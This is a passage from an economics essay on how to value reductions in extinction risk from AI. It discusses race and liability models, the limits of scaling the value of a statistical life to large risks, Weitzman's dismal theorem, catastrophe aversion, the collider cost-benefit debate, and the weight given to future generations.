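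*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the risk of a catastrophe deters no one from launching, however large the catastrophe would be. It would hurt every player equally, whoever launches, so it cancels out when a player compares launching now with letting a rival go first. The two models differ over whether one player's restraint lowers the total risk, which determines whether a firm has a reason to slow down.

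There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that built up risk to themselves. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a leader that pulls further ahead could make its rivals more reckless.

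### Making developers liable

Liability is the usual legal remedy when one party imposes a risk on another. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that it directly addresses the central problem with advanced AI, which is that developers don't bear the catastrophic risks they create. If a company had to pay for every expected death, it would stop building an AI that carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, because it would owe $34 trillion for Americans alone.

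No company could pay that, and after an extinction there would be no one to sue it. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that show a larger disaster was possible. Suppose an AI system kills 100 people in an accident that had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in extinction. Ordinary damages at $10 million per life would be $1 billion, and the extinction risk to Americans would add $3.4 billion, which a large company could pay. If the chance had been one in a thousand, the addition would be $3.4 trillion, which it couldn't pay. The approach also fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe. The post also points out that a company's advances may push its rivals to hurry, and that no court could reasonably hold the company responsible for that.

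The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that a developer might pass its liability on to customers by charging higher fees.

Full liability isn't always best, even when companies can pay. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for weaknesses. Early access to an AI model gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. But if the attacker expects the repairs, it hurries, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. In that case, partial liability is better. With a long enough head start, full liability becomes best,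 although the delay keeps other users waiting. The model covers breaches that a bank can survive, not extinction, but its attacker responds to precautions much as a rival in an AI race might.

### Free-riding between countries

No court can make one country pay for the risk it imposes on another. Chevalier expects that if rich countries pay for research on AI safety, others may benefit without contributing. This already happens with asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, by her generous estimate, and other countries spend almost nothing.

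Countries may find it harder to cooperate on slowing down than on research. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains its AI development, other countries may respond by taking more risk, especially poorer ones that would gain more from quick growth. In the two-country example above, a country that waits while its rival races gets the worst outcome in the table. Chevalier also notes that Europe designed its Hera mission to study the asteroid that NASA had deflected, so countries can cooperate on a shared danger. But neither mission required anyone to give up a profitable technology.

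### If the rival goes ahead anyway

The best argument for racing is that if a rival will build dangerous AI regardless, a country should count only the risk its own decision adds. A more careful country might even lower the total risk by launching first. For example, the rival might be going to launch in two years with a 5 percent extinction risk, while the careful country could launch now with a 4 percent risk.

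| What happens | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|
| The careful country stays out | 5% |
| It launches first, and the rival never launches | 4% |
| It launches first, and the rival launches anyway | about 9% |
| It cuts corners to win, raising its risk to 6%, and the rival never launches | 6% |

If the rival never launches, racing makes the world safer and brings the benefits sooner. If the rival launches anyway and the two risks are independent, racing adds almost 4 percentage points of risk. That is far more than arriving two years earlier can justify under Jones's parameters, even with the medical gains. The argument for racing therefore holds only if the first system prevents or replaces the second, even if the leader is more careful.

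A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to pause. Bostrom considers this the most attractive kind of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. On his assumed rates of progress, pausing for less than four months after the system exists would reduce a 5 percent risk to about 3.5 percent. On Jones's parameters, the loss from that delay is only 0.1 to 0.2 points. But Bostrom estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, and a company that fears losing it will be reluctant to pause.

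Government pauses could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways they could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, and AI might then advance suddenly when the pause ended. A premature pause might discredit a later, more useful one, and a temporary ban might become permanent. When two countries are equally advanced in AI, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

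Whether racing or slowing down is safer therefore depends on the rival and the technology. The case for racing is strong if the rival won't slow down in return, if the leader really is safer and will use its lead, and if the leader's system would stop a more dangerous one. The case for slowing down is strong if the rival is hurrying mainly because it fears losing, if each side can check what the other is doing, and if another year of research would lower the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could find out something about the rival. It is harder to establish how much a year of research would reduce the risk of extinction, because no one has yet measured that risk.

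## Why the figure cannot simply be multiplied up to large risks

The VSL is the rate at which a person would pay to remove the first tiny part of a risk. Multiplying $10 million by 1 percent applies that rate to the whole risk, even though each further dollar is harder to give up. Jones's utility function lets us calculate the size of this error.

Suppose gamma is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1. A year's utility is then *ū* − 1/*c*, and a remaining-life ratio of 180 makes the rest of a person's life worth 180 units of utility. A risk δ of losing it costs her 180 × δ. Giving up a share α of one year's consumption costs her 1/(1 − α) − 1. The most she will pay is the α at which the two costs are equal:

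1/(1 − α) − 1 = 180 × δ

For a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 1.8, so 1 − α is 1/2.8 and α is 64 percent. Scaling in proportion gives 180 percent of a year's consumption, which she doesn't have. If she can pay over ten years, each year's sacrifice has to cover only a tenth of the loss. Then 1/(1 − α) − 1 = 0.18, and she will pay 15 percent a year, against 18 percent by proportion. (These sums leave out discounting.)

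The table gives the total payment as a percentage of one year's consumption.

| Risk removed | By proportion | Paid in one year | Paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 153% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 643% |

The $100,000 that Jones attaches to a 1 percent risk therefore falls to $36,000 if people have to pay it out of one year's consumption, and to $85,000 if they have ten years. Jones has a decade or two of spending in mind, so proportional scaling is a modest error in his case. The error is serious for a 10 percent risk, the low end of Amodei's range. Scaling implies that people would give up 180 percent of their consumption every year for ten years, but the most they would pay is 64 percent.

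Gamma hardly matters when people have ten years to pay for removing a 1 percent risk. They would give up 16 percent a year under log utility and 14 percent with gamma at 3. If they had to pay within one year, they would give up 83 and 53 percent, respectively.

Jones runs into the same problem in his 2025 paper. A rough formula tells him to spend 40 percent of GDP on safety, and he remarks that this is too large for the approximations behind it to hold. His numerical solution is the 15.8 percent baseline. When he halves the risk, the two methods nearly agree, at 10 and 8.3 percent. (All four figures share the model's mismatch of units.)

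### The price of avoiding Covid-19

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, made this kind of calculation early in the pandemic. They asked what share of one year's consumption everybody would give up to avoid all the deaths. By proportion, the share is the rise in mortality times the life-year ratio times the years that the average victim would otherwise have lived:

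0.81% × 6 × 14.5 = 70.5%

The 0.81 percent comes from an early study by Imperial College London, which assumed that three quarters of the population would catch the virus if nobody took precautions. The figure of 14.5 years is low because most victims were old. Hall and colleagues also tried a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, based on antibody tests in Indiana. With gamma at 2, the exact answers are much lower than the proportional ones:

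| Mortality | By proportion | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.44% | 38.4% | 27.7% |

The exact answer is also less sensitive to the VSL. At the higher mortality rate, increasing the life-year ratio from 5 to 7 raises the proportional answer from 59 to 82 percent, but the exact answer only from 37 to 45 percent.

Americans were consuming $14.7 trillion a year, and 41 percent of that is $6.1 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam got a higher figure, $7.9 trillion, even though they assumed a million fewer deaths, because they valued every life-year at the same price no matter how much people had already given up. Zingales assumed many more deaths, with 50 years lost for each, and valued the lost lives at $65 trillion. People could not have paid that in a single year, because it is more than four years of American consumption.

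The 28 percent that Jones later quotes is the exact answer for the lower mortality rate. It is the share of consumption people would give up to prevent every death, which no policy could have done, and it assumes they take the whole cut in a single year. Hall and colleagues note that a country could spread the loss by cutting investment instead, which would put the answer somewhere between the two columns.

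Avoiding an extinction risk of the same size would be worth more, because extinction would threaten the young as much as the old. With 40 years of life lost per death instead of 14.5, avoiding a 0.44 percent risk would be worth 51 percent of one year's consumption.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to bear it

Nobody can pay more than she has, so willingness to pay has a ceiling even for avoiding certain death. Hugonnier and colleagues, cited in Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), studied the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people. They estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million, but found that a person would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, an amount they call the value of life "at gunpoint". An average person therefore couldn't spend much more than the VSL of her own money to avoid certain death, although Martin and Pindyck write that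 people might. A society might spend that much to rescue her.

Compensation has no such ceiling, and with bounded utility it can become infinite. In Jones's 2023 model with gamma at 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never exceed 7. Suppose someone offers a permanent rise in consumption to *c* times today's level, together with a one-time risk *p* of death, and consumption would not otherwise grow. Accepting makes sense only if

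(1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) ≥ 6

Even infinite consumption makes the left side only 7 × (1 − *p*), which is below 6 once the risk exceeds one in seven. No payment would offset a greater risk than that. (With ordinary growth, the limit is the 7.1 percent cutoff from Jones's 2023 paper.)

The next table uses the same utility function to compare the permanent cut in consumption people would accept to remove a risk with the permanent rise they would need in exchange for bearing it.

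| Risk | By proportion | Cut to remove it (WTP) | Rise to bear it (WTA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no amount |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, roughly the yearly risk of death in a dangerous job, the three columns agree. In theory, a VSL from the labour market can therefore measure either willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA), although in surveys the two differ widely even for injuries. At a risk of 10 percent, the payment people would need to accept the risk is more than five times what they would pay to avoid it.

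Going ahead with a dangerous AI because it will make people richer adds a risk in exchange for a gain, so the last column applies. A government that multiplied the VSL by a 10 percent risk would conclude that a 60 percent rise in consumption was adequate compensation, but on these assumptions people would need their consumption to triple.

Jones's 2023 cutoffs avoid this error because they compare the whole future with AI to the whole future without it. But the results for large risks depend heavily on the shape of the utility function. Under log utility, people would need 6.2 percent more consumption to bear a 1 percent risk, almost the same as with gamma at 2. For a 14 percent risk, they would need 166 percent more under log utility and 4,200 percent more with gamma at 2. Researchers therefore can't distinguish between the two functions from the compensation people require for small risks.

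The study of US soldiers is the best available check on this model, and suggests the figures in the last column may be too low. Between a 0.1 percent and a 2.4 percent risk, compensation per unit of risk rises by about a fifth in the model, whereas the VSL of men in combat occupations rose elevenfold. If that rise reflects what each man would have demanded, rather than differences between men who faced different risks, then the compensation people demand per unit of risk grows much faster than the model predicts.

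### People who are already in danger

The calculations so far start with someone who faces no other danger. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, studied how much people will pay when they already face a high risk. They contrast the dead-anyway effect, which makes people in danger more willing to spend money, with an opposing "high-payment" effect. A person who buys a large reduction in risk becomes poorer as she pays for it, so she gives up each further dollar less willingly.

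In their example, a person with wealth of 50 can lower her risk of death from 25 percent to 18.75 percent. Under their utility function, if we take what someone in almost no danger would pay for a small reduction in risk and scale it up to a reduction of this size, we get 16. Her higher starting risk raises the figure to 20. But 20 is a large part of her wealth, which limits what she would actually pay to 15.7, so the two effects nearly cancel.

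The dead-anyway effect is stronger when the reduction is small compared with the risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that a rational person should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a revolver than to remove the only bullet, although most people feel the opposite. The high-payment effect is stronger when the reduction is large. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but one person facing the whole 10 percent risk would hardly pay as much. When people are instead compensated for accepting a risk, the effect of wealth is reversed, and concentrating the risk on one person raises the payment needed.

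Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and doesn't care about leaving bequests should pay only 11 percent more for a slight reduction in risk than someone who considers herself safe. Different beliefs about AI risk can thus give people who value their lives equally different VSLs, but the effect is small unless the perceived risk is very high.

Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should remove the dead-anyway effect from their calculations. A dying patient may reasonably spend her savings on a slim chance of a cure, but public money comes mostly from people who will survive and still have a use for it. If people of equal wealth had to agree on a rule before they knew who would fall ill, they would choose to buy the most safety per dollar, whoever was in danger. This argument doesn't apply to an extinction risk that everyone faces equally, because extinction would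 make the taxpayers' money useless too.

*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, a 2002 CESifo working paper, notes that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation depends on the absence of annuities and life insurance. With them, a person could trade money she would leave at death for money to spend while alive. But nobody would buy a claim that paid out only after human extinction, so financial markets couldn't remove the dead-anyway effect for extinction risk from AI.

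### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes might be. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. With constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, that unit becomes immensely valuable if future consumption is close to zero. If the probability of such outcomes doesn't shrink fast enough as they get worse, the expected value of the extra unit is infinite, and no sacrifice today seems too large.

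Economists call a probability distribution fat-tailed if the probability of outcomes declines slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails follow from limited data. Even if future growth followed a bell curve, people would have to estimate the curve's width from a few observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be if the width were known.

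A simpler case shows how the infinity arises. With gamma at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/*c*², which is 1 at today's level. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster after which consumption is equally likely to be at any level between today's and some floor *D*. The average value of an extra unit in a disaster is then 1/*D*, so the disaster adds 1% ÷ *D* to the expected value. If the floor is a seventh of today's consumption, the addition is 0.07, which hardly matters. If the floor is a thousandth, the addition is 10, and the disaster outweighs everything else. As the floor approaches zero, the addition grows without limit.

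Weitzman bounded the loss with a parameter that he compared to a VSL for the survival of civilization or of human life as a whole. People's payments to avoid small risks of death imply that death is about as bad as some low but positive level of consumption, which can serve as the floor. With gamma at 2 and a life-year ratio of 6, the floor is one seventh of today's consumption. Doubling the ratio to 12 lowers the floor to one thirteenth and nearly doubles the addition from disaster. The floor makes the expected value finite, but that value depends on how bad one considers the end of civilization, which an ordinary VSL doesn't measure.

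William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. The tails must be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption falls to zero. He also objected that such preferences would make people give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of losing all consumption, for instance from an asteroid, and people plainly don't behave that way.

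Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that fat tails matter less than Weitzman suggested. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify at least as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Climate change is also only one of several possible catastrophes. If each of them justified unlimited spending, a society with a limited income couldn't use Weitzman's theorem to decide what to do.

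These replies are convincing reasons not to take the infinity literally, though Weitzman didn't either. In Martin and Pindyck's later model, even an unbounded loss of welfare raises WTP only to 100 percent of consumption. Weitzman's more modest warning still applies to AI, because the value of preventing a catastrophe can depend mainly on assumptions about the worst outcomes, and there are almost no data to test those assumptions.

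### Several catastrophes at once

A society that would pay to avert any one of several catastrophes may be unwilling to pay to avert them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails in such cases, even if the catastrophes are unrelated. In a talk on the same work, *Death and Destruction* (2017), they give an example with five catastrophes, where averting any one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself but it may be best to avert only three.

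The utility function from the start of this discussion gives an even smaller number in a simple case. Suppose people face five dangers, each with a 1 percent risk of death, and can remove any of them for 30 percent of one year's consumption. They would pay up to 64 percent to remove one, so each passes the test. But the sacrifice hurts more each time:

| Dangers removed | Gain in utility | Loss from paying | Net gain |
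|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 9.0 | −3.6 |

People should remove two of the dangers and live with the rest. Removing a third danger would leave them with a tenth of their consumption for the year, and they couldn't afford to remove a fourth. Separate estimates of the value of preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war therefore can't be added up to give a budget. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* avoids this problem by valuing a halving of all non-natural catastrophic risks together, but observes that most economic models still treat such hazards independently.

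People can also be willing to pay more to avoid one danger when they face others. Martin and Pindyck calculate the share of consumption people would give up permanently to avoid pandemics that arrive about once every 50 years and kill about 4 percent of the population on average. With gamma at 3, the share is about 10 percent. Roughly two fifths of that comes from the separate danger of economic collapse, because people who may become poor anyway have more reason to avoid a further loss. People would give up about 23 percent to avoid economic collapses alone, but less than 31 percent to avoid both dangers, which is below the 33 percent sum of the two figures.

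To compare deaths with lost income, Martin and Pindyck convert each death into an equally bad fall in consumption. They assume a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and a gamma of 2. A death is then as bad as an 88 percent fall in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everybody's consumption. Multiplying seven by 5 percent would give 35 percent.

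They defend using the VSL for pandemics because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying, but they warn against adding up VSLs when many lives are at stake. Their VSL would put the total value of American lives at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Their case for more spending doesn't depend on this high VSL. Even if it were only two or three times lifetime consumption, people would still give up 4 to 9 percent of their consumption to avoid pandemics.

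The conversion works much less well for extinction. If each person's death is as bad as an 88 percent fall in their consumption, the death of all Americans is no worse than all of them living on about $7,000 a year, and many millions of people live on less than that today.

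## Why extinction is not the sum of individual deaths

Multiplying the VSL by the number of people who might die can give the wrong answer even when the risk is tiny. Jones concedes at the end of his 2023 paper that, in his model, the death of 10 percent of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases, and the model includes no other harm. In the United States, the first would kill 34 million people and leave 306 million alive, while the second would have a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing all 340 million.

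Jones adds that many people feel extinction risks are different, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk from AI. Chevalier makes a similar objection to Jones's 2025 paper. To apply the VSL to extinction, she writes, Jones must assume that the cost of losing all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each life separately. But she thinks this assumption could also overstate the cost, because the public may regard extinction as less costly than that sum.

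### The price of the end of the world

Lawyers debated this question about particle colliders before economists debated it about AI. A few critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), on Long Island, might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner applied a cost-benefit analysis to the collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and Johnson (2009) criticized that analysis in detail in *The Black Hole Case*.

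Posner valued each life at $50,000. Six billion lives came to $300 trillion, which he doubled as a crude allowance for future people and then discounted to $500 trillion. He put the risk of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years. With $2.1 billion of scientific benefits and $1.7 billion of costs, the net benefit was

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1 million) = −$0.1 billion

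so the collider narrowly failed.

Johnson shows how fragile this verdict is by changing two of the guesses. Valuing each life at $35,000 and assuming somewhat larger scientific benefits, he gets a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, which would lower the gain to about $0.95 billion. Changing only the value of a life to $35,000 also reverses the verdict, but the net gain is just $50 million.

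Johnson's main objection is to Posner's figure of $50,000 per life. Posner knew that wage studies put the value of a life at around $5 million. He reduced it a hundredfold because he thought the payment people want for bearing a risk isn't proportional to the risk. They might demand an infinite sum to face a 1 in 2 chance of death, and he conjectured that they might ask nothing for a minuscule one. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad whether its probability was high or low. At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion.

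Johnson then adds future people. If a year of life is worth $129,000, a population of six billion lasting until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, in about five billion years, would be worth $3.87 septillion. But he also finds a case for valuing the loss at zero, since many future lives might be miserable, no one would be left to grieve, and American common law awards no damages for death itself. The table shows the highest ten-year risk at which the collider would be worth running, using Posner's figures for everything else.

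| Value of avoiding extinction | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | any risk |
| $500 trillion (Posner) | 1 in 1.25 million |
| $30 quadrillion ($5 million per life) | 1 in 75 million |
| $3.87 septillion (with future people) | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Infinite | none |

The last row is as useless as the first because, if extinction is an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it is an infinite expected loss, while a risk of exactly zero is no expected loss. Two physicists had concluded that the newer Large Hadron Collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and Johnson points out that this could mean either a tiny risk or none. Cancelling the experiment wouldn't help much, since almost any course of action has some remote chance of ending in extinction.

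Johnson is right about the $50,000 figure. In the standard theory, payments become more nearly proportional to risk as the risk shrinks, so the value per life should not collapse. In the British road surveys, people offered more per unit of risk for smaller reductions, the opposite of what Posner assumed. But Johnson goes too far in calling it irrational to value large and small risks differently. A person can sensibly ask for more than ten times as much to face ten times the danger, because each further dollar is worth less to her. For AI, Posner's own reasoning would raise the value per life, because a 1 percent risk of death is far larger than most of the job risks behind the $5 million estimate.

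Neither of them explains what a sum like $30 quadrillion could mean, when all the wealth in the world is well under $1 quadrillion. The sum is a rate, not an amount that anyone would pay or receive, just as a speed of 60 miles an hour can describe a car that drives for only one minute. It is useful only for multiplying by small probabilities. At $10 million each, the lives of today's eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would then be worth $80 billion, or $10 per person, which people in rich countries could easily pay. A 1 percent reduction would be worth $800 trillion, about seven years of the world's output.

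### Equal risks and large disasters

Even when the probability is small enough, a planner may care about how deaths are grouped. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. Someone who prefers the risk with the narrower spread is catastrophe averse.

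Their example is the American president and vice president, who don't fly together. Suppose any flight has a 1 percent chance of crashing. If they share a plane, there is a 1 percent chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98 percent chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01 percent chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but flying separately makes the country much less likely to lose both leaders.

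The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares a certainty that 200 people will die with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million will. Each risk has an expected toll of 200 deaths. He would deal with the second risk first, because losing two thirds of all Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. On this view, adding up the VSLs of everyone who would die understates how bad extinction would be.

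How much too low the sum is depends on how much weight each death gets when everyone dies, which nobody has measured. Suppose that weight rises or falls with a fixed power of the death toll. In the British transport surveys, a death in an accident that killed a few dozen people counted between 0.79 and 1.18 times as much as a separate death. If we take 30 deaths as typical and extend the same curve to eight billion, preventing extinction would be worth between 0.2 and 3 times the usual sum. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows that a preference with little effect on the value of preventing a train crash could greatly change the value of preventing extinction.

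Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proves that anyone who prefers risks to be spread equally, and judges them by the number of deaths, must prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a fixed number with the same expected value. The rows below show why, using two people. In each row, the expected number of deaths is one, and the two people's fates are independent.

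| Risk to A and to B | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% and 25% | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The chance that both die is A's risk multiplied by B's. For a given sum of the two risks, that product is largest when they are equal. Making the risks more equal, and so fairer, raises the chance of two deaths and the chance of none by the same amount. A planner who wants fair risks must therefore rank the bottom row first, while a catastrophe-averse planner must rank it last.

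Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, put this conflict to the public by asking whether the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* people is as bad as giving each of them an independent 1 in *N* risk of death. Most people's answers suggested an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed later studies and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

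Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, which extinction risks are not. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the result to linked risks and identifies when more equality and a stronger link make a situation more catastrophic. Human extinction is an extreme case, because everyone faces the same risk beforehand and meets the same fate afterwards. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes a fair process from a fair outcome, and extinction is fair in both senses. A concern for equality therefore gives no reason to fear extinction more than scattered deaths, and may give a reason to fear it less.

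The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a rule that leads to this conclusion. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then averages those levels over the possible outcomes. Suppose a living person's wellbeing is 100, a dead person's is 0, and the planner dislikes inequality enough to average the square roots. If 10 percent of people are certain to die, the equivalent level is (0.9 × √100)², or 81. If there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, it is 90% × 100, or 90, because everyone is equally well off in either outcome. This planner would consider the certain death of 10 percent of people as bad as a 19 percent risk of extinction, and so would give an expected death from extinction about half the weight of a scattered death.

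Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, connect catastrophe aversion with the weight given to later generations. Suppose, for example, that humanity will last for either one generation or two, with equal chances, and that every generation matters equally. A planner who adds up wellbeing gives a benefit to the second generation half the weight of a benefit to the first, since the second may never exist. A catastrophe-averse planner cares most about the case in which humanity ends early and total wellbeing is low, and only the first generation is alive in that case. If this planner values total wellbeing by its logarithm, the second generation's weight falls from a half to a third of the first's. So the same attitude that places more value on preventing everyone alive from dying together can reduce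 the weight on benefits to their descendants.

These choices can easily matter more than the VSL. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, cite a model by Bommier and colleagues in which pollution may cause something like human extinction. How the model represents risk aversion greatly changes how much to spend on prevention. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* shows that some rules from social choice theory make society treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad, even if each person's utility has a limit, which would return us to the last row of the collider table.

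### Grief and concern for others

When people die together, fewer are left to mourn them. In the 1968 essay that introduced the VSL, Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that all of them live and a 25 percent chance that all of them die. Each person's risk of death is 25 percent either way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together, and that society should encourage them to do so.

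If the grief of survivors is part of what makes a death bad, then extinction is less bad than the same number of deaths spread over many families and years, because it leaves no one to grieve. But this is a weak reason to cut the usual estimate, because an ordinary VSL mostly leaves out other people's grief. The exception is the extra pay a worker asks for because she dreads leaving her family without her, and that part would disappear if they all died together.

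Caring about other people's survival, rather than fearing their loss, has the opposite effect. Suppose a mother values her own life at 100 units and her children's survival at another 40, whether or not she is there to see it. She loses 100 if she dies at work and 140 if everyone dies. A VSL based on her wages would leave out the 40, because her job doesn't put her children at risk. The same holds for someone who cares about her country, her language or unfinished scientific work, since she expects all of them to outlast her when she takes a dangerous job.

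Concern for others raises the value of preventing extinction only to the extent that people want others to survive, and not merely to get what they would choose for themselves. Suppose a tax for AI safety costs a man's neighbour exactly what the extra safety is worth to her. She is no better off on balance, so if he cares about her wellbeing as she judges it, his concern adds nothing to the value of the tax. If he cares specifically that she stays alive, regardless of how she would have preferred to use the money, his concern does add to it.

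### People who do not exist yet

The VSL comes from living people's choices about their own risks, so adding it up across the population gives no weight to anyone born later. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh adds up human wellbeing over time, multiplying each moment's wellbeing by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers wellbeing for a while, but extinction sets everything later in the sum to zero, including the wellbeing of people who would have been born centuries from now.

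Extinction also prevents future people from being born, and ethicists disagree about whether that is an additional loss, a dispute Derek Parfit made famous. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, so preventing good lives from starting is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Surveys use a milder version of Parfit's comparison, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of humanity, or everyone. On the total view, the step from 80 percent to everyone is by far the larger loss, while on a strict person-affecting view it is smaller than the step from nobody to 80 percent.

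Some doubt that extinction would be bad. Chevalier cites Torbjörn Tännsjö's 2023 chapter "Does It Matter if We Go Extinct?" as a sign that philosophers disagree. Johnson's worry about miserable lives is one possible reason for doubt. The Australian Treasury lecture mentions another, that the suffering of wild animals may outweigh all the wellbeing on Earth. This doesn't clearly count in favour of extinction, though, because future humans might be able to relieve that suffering.

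For anyone who does count future people, the discount rate largely decides how much they matter. Suppose the population and its living standards stay constant, and everyone alive today has 40 years left. Dividing the discounted value of all future years by the discounted value of the next 40 shows how much future people add:

| Discount rate | Loss from extinction, relative to living people's loss alone |
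|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 3 times |
| 0.1% | 26 times |

At a 5 percent discount rate, future people hardly matter. But as the lecture points out, that rate implies that one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, which few people would accept.

In his 2025 paper, Jones makes a modest allowance for future people by counting one future generation, as large as today's population. He values each newborn's life at twice an average American's remaining life, since the newborn has about twice as long to live. He says this is equivalent to tripling the value of survival. The best level of safety spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. In the simulations with random inputs, the share in which the country should spend nothing on safety falls from 33 to 15 percent.

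The paper's mismatched units make both percentages too high. With the units matched and a 1 percent risk, counting one extra generation triples the value of survival and raises the baseline recommendation from zero to a little under 3 percent of GDP a year, which is comparable to many countries' military budgets.

Climate economists have found a similar effect. *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, from the Paris School of Economics, describes a model in which a planner who strongly prefers a large total population always chooses stricter limits on warming. When that preference is strongest, the planner almost always picks the 2°C limit, even if the risk of catastrophe is low. Greater aversion to income inequality between generations at first weakens the policy, presumably because later generations are expected to be richer. *Opposite ethical views converge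 under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) finds that the preference for large populations hardly matters once the planner is extremely averse to inequality.

Shulman and Thornley accept that extinction might be an overwhelming loss, but warn that a government acting on that premise would demand far too much of its citizens. It might pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies with even a very small risk, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley instead propose that governments spend only as much on behalf of future people as living citizens are willing to pay. For example, a country might fund refuges to help survivors rebuild if enough people wanted their descendants to have a future.

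### Lives in poorer countries

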